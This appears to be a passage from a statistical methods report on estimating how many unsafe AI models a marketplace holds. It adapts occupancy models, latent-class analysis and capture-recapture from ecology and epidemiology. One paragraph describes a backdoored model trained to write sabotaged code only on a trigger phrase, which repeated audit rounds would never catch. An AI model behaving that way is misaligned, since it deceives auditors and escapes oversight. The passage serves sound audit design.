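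Comparisons between populations are especially vulnerable when the test's error rates differ between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models answer biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler applied Rogan-Gladen with the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with a 95% interval for the difference from −49 to −19.

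Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The tuned prediction-powered method, also using separate labels for each model, got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value.

The same could happen when an auditor compares two marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues' own LLM-based scanner flagged 38.8% of skills on ClawHub and 27.3% on Skills.sh. About 44% of ClawHub's skills include scripts, compared with 12% to 16% on the other platforms. If the scanner raises more false alarms on skills with scripts, part of the gap in flag rates is test error. With a scanner that has the same J as ClawHub's LLM-based scanner, a 6-point difference in false-alarm rates would appear as a difference of about 13 points in corrected prevalence.

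Fiedler recommends reporting J for each population, along with the difference and its interval. A small difference does not by itself justify sharing error rates. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In an audit stratified by popularity, it is safer to collect some human labels in every stratum, because a scanner tested on well-documented popular models may behave differently on obscure ones.

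No correction can help if the test never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flagged share is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate can only be zero, negative or undefined, whatever the true rate.

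The language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use those notes or the model's quality scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An auditor therefore has to measure sensitivity on the final verdict that goes into the count, because the test can miss a problem even when the model recognises it.

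## Learning the miss rate from repeated tests

An auditor without a reference standard can still learn about a test's miss rate by running the test several times on each model. The method comes from ecology. A surveyor who visits a pond once and hears no frogs can't tell whether the pond has none or the frogs were quiet. But if she visits every pond several times, and hears frogs on only one visit in three at the ponds where she hears any, then some of the other ponds probably have frogs too.

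### The occupancy model

*Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (2002) presented the standard version and applied it to frogs and toads at 32 wetlands in Maryland. This version has two unknowns: ψ, the share of sites the species occupies, and *p*, the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site. In an AI audit, each site is a model, and an occupied site is an unsafe model. A visit is a round of probing, in which the auditor sends a fresh set of prompts and a judge decides whether any answer breaks the rule.

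Suppose a model gives *y* hits in *K* rounds. If there is at least one hit, the probability of that particular sequence of results is

ψ × *p*^*y* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *y*)

If there are no hits, the model may be unsafe and have escaped every round, or it may be safe:

ψ × (1 − *p*)^*K* + (1 − ψ)

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all models, and the estimates are the values of ψ and *p* that maximize it. The calculation assumes that safe models never produce a hit, that all unsafe models are equally easy to catch, that rounds are independent, and that no model changes between rounds.

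Suppose 20% of 1,000 models are unsafe, each round of testing has a 30% chance of catching each unsafe model, and the auditor runs three rounds. The table shows the expected results with and without false alarms.

| Hits in three rounds | 200 unsafe models | 800 safe models, no false alarms | 800 safe models, 2% false alarms per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 800 | 753 |
| 1 | 88 | 0 | 46 |
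| 2 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Without false alarms, only 131 models (13.1%) show a hit, but the auditor can estimate how many unsafe models the tests missed. With three rounds, the number of models with two hits divided by the number with one should equal *p*/(1 − *p*). Here that ratio is 38/88, or 0.43, so *p* is about 0.3. An unsafe model then goes undetected in all three rounds with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. The 131 models are therefore 65.7% of the unsafe ones, so the total is about 200.

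### What false alarms do

If the judge also flags safe models in 2% of rounds, the share of models with at least one hit rises to about 18%. This is close to the true 20%, but only because 47 false alarms partly offset 69 missed models. After ten rounds, about 34% of models would have at least one hit, because safe models would have had more chances to trigger a false alarm.

Correcting only for misses makes the three-round estimate worse. The standard model treats the extra single hits as evidence that unsafe models are hard to catch. It estimates *p* at 24% instead of 30%, which implies that the tests missed many more unsafe models and that 32% of models are unsafe.

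Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, added a false-alarm rate, *f*, to the model. The probability of a sequence with *y* hits becomes

ψ × *p*^*y* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *y*) + (1 − ψ) × *f*^*y* × (1 − *f*)^(*K* − *y*)

One bird survey covered 50 stops along a route 11 times each. For the song sparrow, the estimated false-alarm rate was only 1.9%, but allowing for false alarms lowered estimated occupancy from 52.1% to 41.1%.

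The formula has two solutions that fit equally well. For example, the likelihood is the same whether 80% of sites are occupied, with a detection rate *p* of 70% and a false-alarm rate *f* of 40%, or 20% are occupied, with *p* at 40% and *f* at 70%. Assuming that *p* is larger than *f* rules out the second solution, and most auditors would accept that assumption.

Surveyors recorded ovenbirds at 84% of stops, but with the new model, Royle and Link estimated occupancy at 42.5% and the false-alarm rate at 16.5%. The ovenbird has a distinctive call, and they found it hard to believe that trained observers had misheard it so often. They suggested that nearly every stop might instead have ovenbirds, which were harder to detect at some stops than at others. Both explanations give exactly the same likelihood, so the counts can't show which is right.

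An auditor could face the same choice. If a group of models produces hits in 2% of rounds, the models may be safe and the judge may wrongly flag them in 2% of rounds, or the models may misbehave in 2% of rounds. The hit counts would be the same, but someone who read the flagged answers could usually tell which explanation was right.

### Confirming some of the hits

Even when the explanation is not in doubt, estimating all three unknowns from hit counts alone takes a lot of data. With 1,000 models and three rounds, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% margin of about ±28 percentage points for ψ. If the auditor already knows the false-alarm rate, the margin falls to about ±6 points.

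Miller, Nichols and colleagues therefore divided detections into certain and uncertain ones in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (2011). Detections classed as certain can occur only at occupied sites. They may come from the same survey as the uncertain ones, as when an observer sees an animal and not just its tracks, or from a second method, such as catching the animal. With two methods, the model needs at least three visits in all, but the second method does not have to cover every site.

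One test used recorded frog calls, so the researchers knew which sites were "occupied". The standard model overstated occupancy by nearly 80%. When a small portion of the true detections were marked as certain, the new models were highly accurate. In simulations, keeping the uncertain detections worked better than discarding them, because they still carry some information.

In the example of 1,000 models, three rounds would produce about 228 hits, few enough for people to read them all. In a larger audit, reviewers might have to check only a sample. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence* (Banner, Irvine and colleagues, 2018) studied this choice for bat calls that software had identified. In simulations based on real surveys, halving the expert checking still gave reasonable estimates of occupancy.

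An auditor could instead take the judge's false-alarm rate from an earlier calibration, if that rate carries over to the models being audited. Banner and colleagues caution that the call libraries used to build bat-identification software do not always come from realistic conditions.

### The pika study

*Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* (Goldman, Shinderman and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of false alarms in field data. The study analysed 5,126 surveys of 771 plots for pikas, small mountain relatives of the rabbit, in five parks in the western United States. Surveyors looked for fresh droppings, fresh piles of stored plants, calls and the animals themselves. The researchers treated all sightings and some of the droppings as proof that pikas were present, so they could estimate the error rates of the other signs.

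The false-alarm rate for calls averaged 4.3% and ranged from 0.5% to 8.6% across parks. For all signs together, it was 8.6%. When the researchers ignored false detections, their estimate of mean occupancy was 9% higher.

Their estimates for the start of the study follow the same pattern as the example of 1,000 models. Taking every survey at face value gave an occupancy of 33.2%. The standard model, which corrects only for misses, raised this to 39.5%, while the model that allowed for both errors lowered it to 28.4%. The errors also created false signs of change. Taking the surveys at face value gave an estimate that pikas disappeared from 26.4% of occupied plots a year, compared with 6.2% under the model that allowed for both errors.

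Pika calls are hard to confuse with those of other species, so Goldman and colleagues think most of the false detections from calls came from real pikas just outside the plot. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by probing an address that forwards requests to another company's model. The harmful answer would be real, but the auditor would attribute it to the wrong deployment.

### Models that are hard to catch

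The occupancy model extrapolates from the unsafe models that the test catches to those it misses. If the missed ones are harder to catch, the estimate is too low. Suppose half of the 200 unsafe models produce a hit in 55% of rounds and the other half in only 5%. The average is still 30%, and there are no false alarms. After three rounds, the standard occupancy model estimates that 12% of models are unsafe, when the true share is 20%. Ten rounds raise the estimate only to 14%.

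*Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which birds occupy 80% of sites but are nearly always heard at some of them and hardly ever at others. The standard model estimates 52% occupancy from two visits per site and 64% from ten. With two visits, the results are almost the same as if 50% of sites were occupied and every occupied site had an 80% detection rate.

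They also simulated 9,000 surveys and fitted three kinds of occupancy model to each. The estimates ranged from 94% too low to 400% too high. It took between 3 and 20 visits to notice that detection varied between sites, so an auditor learns little from a good model fit after three rounds. The fit tests were weakest with few visits, when the estimates were least accurate.

One of the three models lets *p* vary between sites according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its average error was within 5% with at least five visits. But it strongly overestimated occupancy with two visits, and its worst errors were larger than those of the other models. Choosing a different curve may not help. Royle (2006) showed in *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that different assumptions about how detection varies can fit the same data equally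 well but give very different occupancy estimates.

Some unsafe models may be almost impossible to catch. A developer could train a model to write sabotaged code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If one round in 1,000 included the phrase, the auditor would need about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of catching the model. If no round ever included it, *p* would be zero and the model would look the same as a safe one, however many rounds the auditor ran. If 5% of all models had triggers that never came up in testing and another 20% were unsafe in ordinary use, the occupancy model could at best estimate that 20% were unsafe.

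The opposite problem arises if a single bad answer makes a model unsafe. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so many might break a rule once in a million attempts. As the number of rounds grew, the share of models counted as unsafe could approach 100%. The written definition of "unsafe" should therefore set a minimum, such as a violation in at least 1% of rounds. Models below that minimum count as safe but may still occasionally break a rule, so they produce a small false-alarm rate even when the judge makes no mistakes.

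### Rounds that are not independent

Repeating a test adds information only if the result can change. Suppose the auditor sends the same prompts three times to models that always give the same answer to the same prompt. If 20% of models are unsafe and the test detects 30% of those, 6% of all models show three hits and the rest show none. Fitting the occupancy model to these results gives an estimated miss rate of zero and an estimated prevalence of 6%.

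Test rounds that partly repeat each other cause a milder version of this error. Rhinehart and colleagues note that closely spaced bird surveys can record the same burst of song, which makes detection look easier than it is and occupancy look lower than it is. Rounds that use slight rewordings of the same few prompts could have the same effect.

A shared judge can also cause errors in the other direction. Suppose 2% of safe models answer in a style that the judge always mistakes for a violation, perhaps because they repeat a harmful request before refusing it. All 16 of these models would show hits in all three rounds, compared with only about five unsafe models. Without human review, the safe models would look like the clearest violations in the audit.

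Ecologists have a similar problem with software that identifies animals. Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025), in *A classification-occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, warn that sound-recognition models tend to confuse species with similar calls, so their mistakes aren't random. They built an occupancy model that uses the software's confidence scores to estimate which detections are real. In simulations it was mostly more accurate than models that ignored missed or false detections, but it was no better at distinguishing occupied from unoccupied sites when they checked it against separate data.

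Good design can reduce some of this dependence. MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, recommend rotating observers among sites and changing the order of visits, so that one observer's habits do not affect every result from a site. An auditor can likewise draw new prompts for every round and rotate several judges across each model's rounds. Rotating judges helps less if they all run on the same language model.

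### Using several different tests

Instead of repeating one test, an auditor can run several different tests once each and use latent-class analysis. "Latent" means that nobody observes directly whether a model belongs to the safe or the unsafe class. Each test has its own sensitivity and specificity, and the probability of a pattern of results is

ψ × (product of each result's probability if the model is unsafe) + (1 − ψ) × (product of each result's probability if it is safe)

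Royle and Link's model is a special case in which all the tests have the same error rates.

Two tests are not enough. They involve five unknowns (ψ and four error rates) but provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of their four possible result patterns must add up to 100%. Three tests involve seven unknowns and provide seven independent numbers, which leaves none for checking whether the assumptions hold. Four tests involve nine unknowns and provide 15 independent numbers.

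Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the tests' errors are independent. Among unsafe models, a miss by one test must not make a miss by another more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among safe models. Suppose an auditor uses three scanners without knowing that two of them run the same engine, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a marketplace where 4.8% of listings are unsafe, those two scanners flag the same 9.1% of listings. Using latent-class analysis, the auditor would conclude that both scanners are perfect and that prevalence is 9.1%. The third scanner could not correct this, because the auditor would attribute every disagreement to its errors.

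The analysis divides listings into the two classes that best explain the pattern of flags. If the tests look for different things, these classes may be, for example, skills with and without scripts instead of unsafe and safe ones. As Royle and Link point out for their own model, the analyst cannot determine from the data alone what the classes mean. Human reviewers could check whether the classes match the audit's rule by examining some listings from each.

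Using very different methods makes shared errors less likely. *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2013) combined hunters' reports of wolves in Montana with the locations of radio-collared wolves. The hunters made mistakes but covered a large area, while the collars gave certain locations for only some packs. The researchers had to assume that the packs hunters saw most easily were no more likely than others to have a collared wolf. An auditor who combined user complaints with expert investigations would need a similar assumption, which would fail if popular models attracted more of both.

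### More rounds or more models

An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more models and testing each one more often. MacKenzie and Royle give the variance of the estimate when *s* sites each get *K* visits and there are no false alarms:

(ψ/*s*) × [(1 − ψ) + (1 − *p*\*) / (*p*\* − *K* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − 1))]

Here *p*\* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, the chance of at least one detection at an occupied site. The first term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the penalty for having to estimate the miss rate. For ψ = 20%, *p* = 30% and a budget of 3,000 rounds, the formula gives these margins:

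| Rounds per model | Models tested | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | ±5.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | ±4.3 |
| 5 | 600 | ±3.8 |
| 10 | 300 | ±4.6 |
| 20 | 150 | ±6.4 |

Moving from two rounds to five improves the estimate even though the auditor tests 900 fewer models. After five rounds, most unsafe models have already produced a hit, so testing more models is a better use of the budget than adding rounds.

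The best number of rounds depends mainly on how easy unsafe models are to catch. At a prevalence of 20%, the best number in MacKenzie and Royle's tables is 15 if *p* is 10%, five if it is 30% and three if it is 50%. More rounds are also worthwhile when unsafe models are common, because only unsafe models provide information about *p*. With *p* at 30%, the best number rises from five to ten when 90% of models are unsafe. Setup costs matter less. If the first round costs ten times as much as each later one, because the auditor has to install the model, the best number at 20% prevalence and a *p* of 30% rises from five to seven.

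An auditor who already knows *p* from a reference standard does not need to repeat the test. Testing 3,000 models once each would then give a margin of about ±2.8 points, which is smaller than the margin for any plan in the table.

Stopping tests of a model after its first hit can also save rounds. In one of MacKenzie and Royle's examples, with 70% of sites occupied and a 40% detection rate, this reduces the expected number of visits from 915 to 578 for the same precision. But it usually gives no advantage when fewer than about 30% of sites are occupied. It is also risky in an AI audit with an imperfect judge, because a single false alarm would end testing of a safe model.

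All these plans assume that unsafe models are equally easy to catch. To check this, an auditor could give most models five rounds and a random subset 50. If 20% of models are unsafe and *p* is 30% for all of them, five rounds should catch 83% of the unsafe models, or about 17 in a subset of 100 models. The remaining 45 rounds should reveal only three or four more. If they reveal ten, and reviewers confirm that the violations are real, the estimate from five rounds is too low.

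## Estimating how many unsafe models no list contains

Repeated testing can show how many unsafe models an audit's tests missed, but only among the models that the auditor tested. Users also report unsafe models, security companies scan for them and researchers collect them. Even combined, the resulting lists leave out the models that nobody has noticed. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two or more lists to estimate how many such models there are.

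### Two lists

The method's name comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If the second catch includes a quarter of the marked fish, it probably includes about a quarter of all the fish. C. G. Johannes Petersen used this reasoning for plaice in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln used it for wild ducks in 1930.

In an AI marketplace, the two catches can be two lists of unsafe models. Suppose users have reported 400 unsafe models, a scanner has flagged 500, and 100 are on both lists. The scanner found 25% of the reported models. If it is equally good at finding unsafe models that nobody reported, its 500 flags are 25% of all the unsafe models, so there are 2,000. The two lists contain 800 different models, which leaves 1,200 on neither.

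If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ models and share *m*, the reasoning sets *m*/*n*₁ equal to *n*₂/*N*, where *N* is the unknown total. Solving for *N* gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With small overlaps, this estimate is too high on average. If the expected overlap is 10 models, chance could easily make it 5 or 15. An overlap of 5 doubles the estimate, while an overlap of 15 lowers it by only a third. An overlap of zero gives no estimate at all. In 1951, Douglas Chapman published a correction that removes most of this bias:

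*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the two lists, this is 401 × 501 / 101 − 1, or about 1,988. The variance of Chapman's estimate is approximately

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)² × (*m* + 2))

which gives a 95% margin of about ±300 models, or 15%. If both lists and the overlap were a tenth as large, the estimate would be 189 and the margin ±81, or 43%. The precision depends mainly on the size of the overlap.

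### Four assumptions

The estimate is reliable only if the set of unsafe models doesn't change while the lists are compiled, every listed model is really unsafe, the auditor can tell when both lists contain the same model, and being on one list doesn't change a model's chance of being on the other. All four conditions can easily fail in AI marketplaces.

Moderation violates the assumption of a closed population. If the marketplace deletes 200 of the 400 reported models before the scan, 1,800 unsafe models remain. A scanner that finds a quarter of them will flag 450, including 50 of the reported ones. The estimate is then 400 × 450 / 50 = 3,600, although there were never more than 2,000. (Ecologists use other methods for populations that change between samples.)

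False alarms also inflate the estimated total. Suppose all 400 models that users reported are unsafe, but 200 of the scanner's 500 flags are wrong. The 100 models on both lists are still unsafe, so removing the false alarms shrinks the scanner's list to 300 but leaves the overlap at 100. The correct estimate is then 400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200, not 2,000. Many scanners for agent skills raise false alarms at least this often, so an auditor should check the flags before using them in the estimate.

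Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If the auditor misses 20 shared models because their names differ between the lists, the apparent overlap falls to 80 and the estimate rises to 2,500. If the auditor wrongly matches 25 pairs of different models, the apparent overlap rises to 125 and the estimate falls to 1,600. Before matching, the auditor has to decide whether a repackaged copy counts as the same model.

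The assumption that the lists are independent usually causes the most trouble. Sometimes one list directly affects the other. A platform may send reported models to its scanner, which increases the overlap. If this produced an overlap of 200, the estimate would be only 1,000. A warning label on flagged models could reduce the overlap by making users feel they need not report them.

Lists can also depend on each other because both favour the same models. Suppose 200 unsafe models are popular and 1,800 are obscure. Each list has an 80% chance of including a popular model and a 5% chance of including an obscure one. Within each group, the lists are independent. Each list should then contain 160 popular and 90 obscure models, or 250 in all. They should share 128 popular models (200 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 4 or 5 obscure ones (1,800 × 0.05 × 0.05). The estimate is

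250 × 250 / 132.5 = 472

when the true total is 2,000. The scanner found 53% of the reported models, but only because most of those were popular. It found 12.5% of all unsafe models. The usual margin of error would be only ±37, so the auditor would report a precise and badly wrong figure.

Binette and Steorts (2021) proved in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that, in large populations, differences in how easy items are to find never bias a two-list estimate upward, as long as each item is equally easy to find for both lists.

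If each list mainly covers a different part of the population, the estimate is too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) describes two equally populous regions. People in one have a 90% chance of being on list 1 and a 10% chance of being on list 2, and in the other region the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in each region, both lists contain 1,000 people but share only 180, so the estimate is about 5,600 instead of 2,000. The same could happen if one list of unsafe models came from English-speaking users and the other from Chinese-speaking users.

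Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs compiled separate lists of uncensored models on Hugging Face. An estimate of the total number of such models based on the overlap between the lists would be hard to interpret, because the two teams used different definitions, finished collecting about eight months apart and both relied heavily on keyword searches. If half of all uncensored models had no chance of appearing in either search, even a perfect analysis of the overlap would estimate only the other half.

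### Strata and covariates

When popularity affects both lists, an auditor can make a separate estimate for each popularity band. In the example with 2,000 unsafe models, this gives 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 popular models and 90 × 90 / 4.5 = 1,800 obscure ones, and both estimates are correct. But the estimate for the obscure models depends on only four or five models that appear on both lists. By Chapman's formula, an overlap of two would give about 2,760 obscure models and an overlap of eight about 920, and neither result would be unusual.

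Stratifying works only if the lists are independent within each band. Popularity bands will not help if both lists also over-represent older models or models with explicit names. Stratifying by more variables soon produces bands in which the lists share no models.

Das and colleagues avoid fixed bands by using covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as a model's age, downloads and publisher. They assume that two of the lists are independent among items with the same covariates. With two lists, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the shares of the listed models with particular characteristics that are on each list, and let *q*₁₂ be the share on both. The chance that a model with those characteristics is on at least one list is then

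*q*₁₂ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂)

Each listed model counts as 1 divided by its chance of appearing on at least one list. In the popularity example, that chance is 96% for a popular model and just under 10% for an obscure one, so each listed obscure model represents about ten obscure models.

The auditor has to estimate the three shares from the data, often with machine learning, and those estimates will contain errors. Das and colleagues designed a "doubly robust" estimator, in which the errors affect the result mainly through their products. The product of two small errors is much smaller than either one, so the total can be accurate even if the estimates of the shares are only fairly good. The estimator does not correct the error that arises if the auditor leaves out a characteristic that affects whether a model appears on each list. It also requires every kind of model to have some chance of being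 on both lists.

### Three or more lists

With a third list, the auditor can detect some kinds of dependence between lists. Each AI model then has one of eight patterns of presence and absence, and the auditor can count the models with every pattern except absence from all three lists. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of the expected number of AI models with each pattern. It has a baseline term, a term for the size of each list and a term for the dependence between each pair of lists. These seven terms can match the seven counts exactly.

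The model leaves out an eighth term, the three-way interaction. Setting this to zero means assuming that the association between lists 1 and 2, measured as an odds ratio, is the same for models on list 3 as for models not on it. The number of models on no list is then

(*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

where *n*₁₁₀, for example, is the number on lists 1 and 2 but not 3.

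Suppose the auditor of the 200 popular and 1,800 obscure models obtains a third list with the same chances of 80% and 5%. The expected counts are:

| Lists that include the model | Number of models |
|---|---|
| All three | 103 |
| Lists 1 and 2 only | 30 |
| Lists 1 and 3 only | 30 |
| Lists 2 and 3 only | 30 |
| List 1 only | 88 |
| List 2 only | 88 |
| List 3 only | 88 |
| None | 1,545 |

If the auditor assumes the three lists are independent, the estimated total is about 540. This assumption fits the data badly, because far more AI models are on all three lists than it predicts. The log-linear model with pairwise terms fits perfectly, but it estimates about 2,600 unlisted AI models and a total of about 3,000. That total is far too high, whereas the estimate from two lists was far too low.

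Binette and Steorts show that with three or more lists, variation in how easy items are to find can bias this kind of estimate in either direction. In one calculation, the chances of being found follow a beta distribution and the lists miss three quarters of the population. With three lists, the estimate was about half the true total even when those chances varied fairly modestly, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Going from two lists to three reduced the bias considerably, but using up to six made little further difference.

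Adding lists also increases the number of observable patterns. Five lists have 31, and some are likely to have a count of zero. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) points out that any such zero makes the log-linear estimate with every term except the highest-order interaction undefined. Analysts usually respond by dropping more interaction terms, which adds assumptions, or by smoothing the counts.

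### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao's method, published in 1987, aims only for a minimum. Let *f*₁ be the number of items on exactly one list, *f*₂ the number on exactly two, and *K* the number of lists. The number on no list is then at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Each item may have its own chance of being listed, but that chance must be the same for every list, and the lists must be independent for any given item. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a lower bound on the number of items on no list, based on the numbers on exactly one list and exactly two lists. If all items are equally easy to find, the bound is about equal to the true number.

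In the three-list example, *f*₁ is 263 and *f*₂ is 90, which gives a lower bound of about 256 unlisted models and a total of about 710. The bound holds, but the total is far below 2,000 because the many obscure models contribute little to the overlap. Such a minimum may still show that a marketplace's moderation team has missed hundreds of unsafe models.

Referrals between lists can make even the minimum wrong. If a warning label discourages users from reporting models that a scanner has flagged, fewer models will appear on two lists, and the supposed minimum may be too high.

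### Different totals from identical data

The three-list example has another uncomfortable feature. Its seven observable counts are exactly what one would expect from each of these populations:

- about 710 unsafe models, if lists 1 and 2 are independent among models that are not on list 3
- 2,000, if there are 200 popular and 1,800 obscure models with the chances given above
- about 3,000, if there is no three-way interaction

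A goodness-of-fit test can't distinguish between them, because all three fit perfectly. Larger lists would make the seven counts more precise but wouldn't show which total is correct. Statisticians call such a total non-identifiable, meaning that the data can't determine it without a further assumption about the models missing from every list.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that analysts often make an assumption about the unseen items without stating it. An analyst who picks the best-fitting statistical model may be choosing between different assumptions of this kind, which can't be tested by how well each model fits. Statistical models with hidden groups of items, such as "popular" and "obscure", have the same problem. If each group can have its own chance of being on each list, the data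 identify the total only when there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two groups require at least four lists.

Their main example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four organisations had together recorded 4,400 different victims. An earlier analysis had assumed no four-way interaction, which gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that the lists compiled by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch were independent gives 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

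Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because they can defend it using what they know about how the lists were made. Both organisations interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither tried to include or exclude people who had spoken to the other. By contrast, few people could say whether a four-way interaction is plausible. An auditor of AI models could argue similarly for two lists after learning how each was compiled, for instance by confirming that a scanner's developers had never used the user reports.

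Defenders of capture-recapture accept that the assumption cannot be tested but reply that analysts can justify it and show how much it affects the estimate. The Kosovo study's team varied the odds ratio between the two lists. Their estimate rose from 9,691 to 12,942 if the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 30% lower for victims missing from the Human Rights Watch list than for victims on it, and to 16,941 if they were about 50% lower.

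An auditor can do the same with the 400 reported and 500 flagged models. If the odds of a user report are half as high for unflagged models as for flagged ones, the number on neither list doubles from 1,200 to 2,400 and the total is 3,200. This analysis is informative only if the auditor tries a wide enough range of odds ratios. In the two-list popularity example, the odds were lower by a factor of nearly 16, which few auditors would think to try.

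Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, combine covariates with log-linear models in search of an assumption that is easier to satisfy. They object that using covariates alone requires an analyst to have measured everything relevant, and that log-linear models usually treat all items as equally easy to find. With the combined method, an auditor might assume, for example, that user reports and scanner flags are independent only among models that have the same covariates *and* are missing from a list kept by security researchers. This is often more believable than independence among all models, since the researchers' list may already include many of the prominent ones. But the assumption can still fail badly, as it did in the three-list example, where the auditor had no covariates and estimated 710.

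Aleshin-Guendel et al. conclude that analysts should not publish an estimate if no assumption is defensible for their lists. You et al. want the assumption to hold by design, which requires planning at least one of the lists for this purpose.

### The dispute over modern slavery

The best-known recent argument over these methods concerns victims of forced labour, sexual exploitation and forced marriage. Ordinary surveys cannot reach most of these people, so researchers use records from police forces, charities and other organisations, in a method they call multiple systems estimation.

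In 2014 the UK Home Office estimated that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) argues that such figures matter for policy and for making the public and politicians aware of the problem.

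The British data, which Binette and Steorts reproduce, covered 2,744 people on five lists. Only 221 of them, or 8.1%, were on more than one list. The estimate that another 7,000 to 10,000 people were on no list therefore depends on how the lists overlapped for those 221 people, and 13 of the 31 possible combinations of lists had no one in them.

Critics led by Whitehead challenged the slavery estimates in 2019, and researchers behind the main studies responded. Binette and Steorts say the exchange nearly repeated one that the statistician Cormack had started in 1999 over similar estimates in epidemiology. Both disputes were about whether the assumptions were sound, the methods robust and the results accurate. The argument goes back to the 1820s, when Adolphe Quetelet gave up a plan to use a related method for a census after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions.

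Binette and Steorts found evidence for both sides. The critics were right to worry about robustness. One widely used program adds interactions between lists if they pass a threshold of statistical significance. Lowering that threshold very slightly from 0.02 changed the 95% interval for the United Kingdom from about 10,000 to 15,000 to about 10,000 to 30,000. Few analysts could justify choosing one threshold over the other.

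Chao's formula can also give misleading results. Applied to the British data, it produces a "minimum" of about 14,600, which is higher than the estimate of about 13,400 obtained by assuming that all five lists are independent. The formula requires each person to have the same chance of being on every list, but the smallest list had 94 people and the largest 1,169.

To test the estimation programs on populations of known size, Binette and Steorts treated one list as the whole population and checked whether the programs could recover its size from the other lists. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers gave the programs only the overlaps among those 40 and compared the estimates with 94. They repeated this for 11 lists from three countries.

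The best program's estimates were about 16% too low on average, and its 95% intervals included the true number 90% of the time. The worst program's estimates were about 40% too low, and its intervals included the true number only 60% of the time. A simple model that assumed independence did about as well as the more complex ones. Individual estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, and the results do suggest that the estimates often have the right order of magnitude. But everyone in the test populations was on at least one organisation's list, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method counts the people it is meant to count, victims who never come into contact with any organisation. An auditor with three or more lists of unsafe models could run the same check, but it would provide equally little evidence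 about how well the method counts unsafe models that are on no list.

### Unreported offenders on Snapchat

An online platform can sometimes use a single list of reported users to estimate how many others behaved offensively but were never reported, if the list shows how many reports each user received. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (Pihur, 2022) presents a model for making this estimate on Snapchat, a messaging app.

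Pihur's method assumes that the number of people each offender targets follows a power law, in which most offenders have one or two targets and a few have very many. It also assumes that each target reports the offender with the same average probability, *p*. Together, these assumptions determine how many offenders should have one report, two reports and so on. The method finds the value of *p* and the power law that best match the observed reports, then calculates the share of offenders with no reports.

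If the power law's exponent is 2.5 and one in ten targets files a report, about 85% of offenders are never reported. A platform with 1,000 reported offenders would then have about 6,600 offenders in total.

In simulations that followed both assumptions, the estimates were close to the truth unless only about 1% of targets reported. The paper gives no estimate for Snapchat. Its evidence for the power law is that the real reports per offender closely follow one, as they would if targets per offender did. Pihur acknowledges that this is consistent with the assumption but doesn't show that it is true.

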